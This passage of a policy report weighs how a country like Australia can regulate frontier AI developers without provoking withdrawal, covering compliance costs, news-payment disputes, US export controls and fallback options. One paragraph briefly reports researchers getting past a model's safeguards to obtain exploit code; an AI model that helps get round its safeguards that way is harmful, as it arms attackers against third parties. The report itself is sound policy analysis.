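The developer would write the documents, but it would do better to leave than to pay for the model change every year. If the $400 million were a one-time cost, the developer would earn it back in 16 months and would probably stay. Officials therefore need to know which costs recur.

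A developer that can avoid the fine by spending $5 million on documents has no reason to leave, even though the fine exceeds a year's local sales and equals five years' local profit. The fine becomes a reason to leave when compliance costs too much, or when the rule is so vague that the developer might be fined despite trying to obey. If the chance of being fined were 20 per cent each year, the expected annual fine would equal a year's local profit. A clear rule reduces this risk without lowering the maximum penalty.

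Developers rarely publish revenue by country, and a local subsidiary's accounts may leave out sales booked elsewhere. To estimate revenue, officials can ask large customers and cloud resellers what they pay. During consultation, they can also ask each developer to estimate the cost of complying with each clause of the bill. Developers have a reason to exaggerate these costs, so officials can compare the estimates with one another and with what the companies already do for the EU.

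Developers also have options that cost them less than leaving, such as holding back the newest model or switching off one feature. Officials should repeat the calculation for each option, because a developer will usually give up the least profitable part of its business first.

The calculation leaves out precedent, which can make withdrawal more or less likely. If ten countries each demanded documents in their own format, the cost of the duty would rise from $5 million to $50 million, and the developer might leave the first country to discourage the rest. But it pays for a model change only once, so it may accept the change early if it expects larger markets to require it anyway. Leaving could also hurt its reputation, because governments elsewhere will hesitate to rely on a company that has abandoned a hospital system over a safety rule.

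The country would also lose if a developer withdrew. If local customers pay $1 billion a year for a service worth $1.6 billion a year to them, they would lose $600 million a year, minus whatever they gain from a substitute, plus the cost of switching. The government would also lose its leverage over the developer but keep some of the risk, because the developer's AI agents could still access the country's websites from abroad.

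### News payments in Canada and Australia

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 required the largest platforms to pay publishers for news. In August 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada instead of paying, and kept everything else running. The government estimated that Meta would owe about C$62 million a year, a small fraction of its Canadian revenue. Judging by that revenue, one would have expected Meta to pay, but it could avoid the payment by giving up only news, which it said made up less than 3 per cent of what users saw in their feeds.

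Canadians lost more than Meta did. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets lost 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram within a year. People fleeing wildfires in August 2023 could not share news reports on Facebook. Google had also threatened to remove news, but doing so would have made its search engine worse, and it agreed to pay C$100 million a year. The government had estimated Google's share at C$172 million.

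Australia had a similar dispute in 2021 over a bill setting rules for bargaining between platforms and news publishers. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, then signed deals with publishers. Facebook blocked news for about a week, along with the pages of some health departments and emergency services, and restored news after the government agreed to amend the bill. The amended law required the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the bargaining rules to it. Publishers received an estimated A$200 million or more a year, although no treasurer applied the rules to either company. In 2024 Meta, Facebook's owner, said it would not renew its deals, and the government had to start designing a new charge.

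Google's conduct suggests that a threat to leave a profitable market is often a bargaining tactic. Meta's suggests that governments should take a threat seriously when the company can easily do without the part of its business at stake. For a frontier developer, that part might be a new agent or an image generator. The developer could not avoid a duty to report incidents by withdrawing a single feature, because the duty is not tied to one.

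### Delayed AI products in the EU

Several companies have released AI products in the EU months after releasing them elsewhere.

| Product | Delay after first release | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Nearly 4 months | The Irish data protection authority wanted more information |
| Meta AI, released in the EU in 2025 | About 18 months | Data protection, including the use of Europeans' posts for training |
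| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2025 | 5 months | Competition rules on opening Apple's systems to rivals |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator, 2025 | Under 3 months | OpenAI gave no detailed reason |

Meta AI launched in the EU with fewer features than the American version. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models also barred people and companies based in the EU from using the weights directly, though they could use products that others had built with the models.

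Every product in the table eventually reached Europe, and the reported reasons for the delays concern privacy and competition law rather than the AI Act's safety duties. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, because companies also stagger releases when they lack translations or computing power. Still, developers will delay releases even in a market of about 450 million people, and they would have less reason to hurry for Australia, which has about 28 million.

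### How Washington has answered foreign technology rules

In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. Canada was about to collect a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, backdated to 2022. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June, three days before the first payment was due, and Canada announced on 29 June that it would drop the tax. The talks resumed, but the concession did not stop the United States, citing other grievances, from raising its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 per cent about a month later.

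In August 2025 Trump extended the threat to digital regulation in general and said he might also restrict exports of American chips. In December the US trade representative named European companies, including Mistral AI, that could face restrictions in retaliation for EU rules. The same month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States.

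Some governments have resisted these threats. The EU fined X in December 2025, and Britain kept its digital services tax when it reached a trade deal with Washington in May 2025. Both have more bargaining power than a small exporter. If a country sells $20 billion of goods a year to the United States, an extra 5 per cent tariff could add as much as $1 billion a year in duties, which equals the hypothetical developer's entire local sales. A government therefore has to estimate the cost of retaliation separately, because it may exceed the cost of anything the developer could do alone.

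Tariffs became somewhat harder to impose quickly in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 still allows tariffs against practices that burden American commerce, but only after an investigation. The United States used it against France's digital tax in 2020, announcing tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods and then suspending them.

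Export controls can take effect faster. In November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule on advanced chips that took effect three days later, before public comment. The US government also kept criticizing foreign rules in late 2026, objecting that Australia's social media law harms free speech. Australia has not yet published an AI bill, so its ministers can still choose duties, such as incident reporting, that are less exposed to the pressure Anton Leicht warns about.

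### The June 2026 directive

A country can lose access to a model without regulating anything. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cyber security work. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about both versions.

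The letter required a licence before Anthropic provided either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It did not order the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the letter took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

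On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. It withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the facts murky at the time and criticised the letter for applying no set standard. Most of the later technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome.

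The legal basis was also new. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that an executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government reviews of new models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not, in itself, an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department withdrew the controls within weeks, so other governments cannot assume American courts would stop a second directive.

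*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the episode as evidence that dependence on foreign models has become a national security problem. Allies initially got no exemption, and businesses using the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, usually with no contractual remedy. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 countries were "quite annoyed and upset".

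For most users, 18 days without one company's newest models was only a nuisance, because its older models and its competitors' models stayed on sale. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger is mostly in the future, since attackers still get in mainly through basic security failings. The danger will grow as hospitals and power companies come to rely on frontier models to find and fix flaws. The June interruption also looks less like an isolated case now that the White House has blocked British testers for 17 days in September.

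Such orders harm American interests too. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argues that the directive damaged the administration's plan to spread American AI abroad. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue from foreign customers and will lobby against losing it. In June, however, the US government overrode those interests within a day.

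### Acting together and phasing duties in

If several countries adopt the same rule, complying can become more profitable for a developer than withdrawing. The hypothetical model change costs $400 million a year however many countries require it. At a 30 per cent margin, the developer needs $1.33 billion of revenue from those countries to cover that cost. Australia's $1 billion would be enough if a partner added $340 million. The developer also spends less on paperwork if each country accepts the same documents, including those it already files under a foreign regime.

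Chatham House expects shared approaches to work best among states that face the same threats, trust one another and can enforce discipline. A developer could offer one state in the group early access or a data centre in return for a weaker rule, and the US government could threaten the state that exports most to the United States. The partners could agree in advance not to accept better terms separately, but negotiating such an agreement takes time. Meanwhile, Australia could legislate for duties it can enforce alone and delay the start of model-level duties until enough partners have adopted them.

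Phasing duties in gives developers time to build reporting systems and the regulator time to learn. It also makes compliance easier to afford if the market is growing. If local profit rises by 40 per cent in a year, from $300 million to $420 million, the developer can afford the $400 million change. But local customers will depend more on the product by then, and companies will use the extra time to lobby against the later stages. The statute should therefore fix the dates and require a minister to give public reasons for any postponement.

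### Using several suppliers

A hospital that can switch between two developers' models will cope if one developer withdraws. Maintaining this option mostly takes staff time, because the hospital must connect both models to its systems, test each on its tasks and repeat the tests after updates. Governments can make this easier by requiring suppliers to use common interfaces and data formats. Chatham House also suggests reserving money and negotiating with alternative suppliers before an emergency.

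Two American suppliers give little protection if Washington restricts both. Buying one model through two cloud companies gives even less, as customers found in June. Adding a European or Chinese supplier spreads the political risk, but European models are less capable, and Chatham House warns that buying from all sides may make each of them suspicious. Paying for the added supplier makes sense where an interruption would endanger people, while depending on one supplier is acceptable for tasks such as drafting letters.

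### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models offer stronger protection, because no government can remotely switch off a copy running on a country's own computers. The best of them are now useful general-purpose systems, but they still trail the leading closed models on cyber tasks. The British and American institutes found this in their joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. On AISI's 32-step company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It took over the whole network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

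The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would lose less than these figures suggest. Fable 5's filters block some harmless security work by design, and Anthropic made them stricter when it restored access. A defender with a weaker open model might complete some tasks that those filters block.

Running a model costs much more than keeping its weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, almost all the memory of a server with eight 192-gigabyte chips, which leaves little room for handling users' requests. A national service would need many such servers and engineers to keep them secure.

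Access to future open models is also uncertain. The American government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their best models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep lawfully obtained weights and the means to run them, instead of relying on a download site. A Chinese model running on an isolated Australian server would send no data to China, but testers would still have to check it for unsafe behaviour and hidden flaws.

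### Domestic computing capacity

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that building enough capacity to run models for government and critical infrastructure would cost a country between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training frontier models is far more expensive. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, not counting electricity, researchers or the next cluster. The Economist's *How nations can secure Artificial Intelligence* calls state-backed attempts to catch up "doomed", noting that OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion.

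Even modest computing capacity takes time to build. The Economist puts the average wait for a grid connection at three years in Britain and three and a half in South Korea. A government that wants a fallback sooner would have to reserve space in existing data centres, under contracts that give essential services priority in an emergency.

Domestic data centres also run mostly on American chips. The November 2026 rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying customers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A locally owned data centre in Singapore, the kind a government would build to reduce its dependence, may therefore need a licence when an American-owned one there does not.

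Australia is not among the five countries, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule lets the department add others. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts providing large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, counted across linked data centres. A data centre that serves only Australian agencies would not trigger this part of the rule, but its owner would still need American approval for replacement chips if the department added Australia to the list.

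A country can also use data centres to bargain. The Economist suggests that developers might promise a country that hosts their data centres the same models they sell in America. Such a promise would discourage a developer from withdrawing or delaying a release, and give it a reason to lobby for the host in Washington. The developer would still have to obey an export order, so essential services would need a tested fallback. They could practise by switching off their main model for a day each year and recording which tasks stop.
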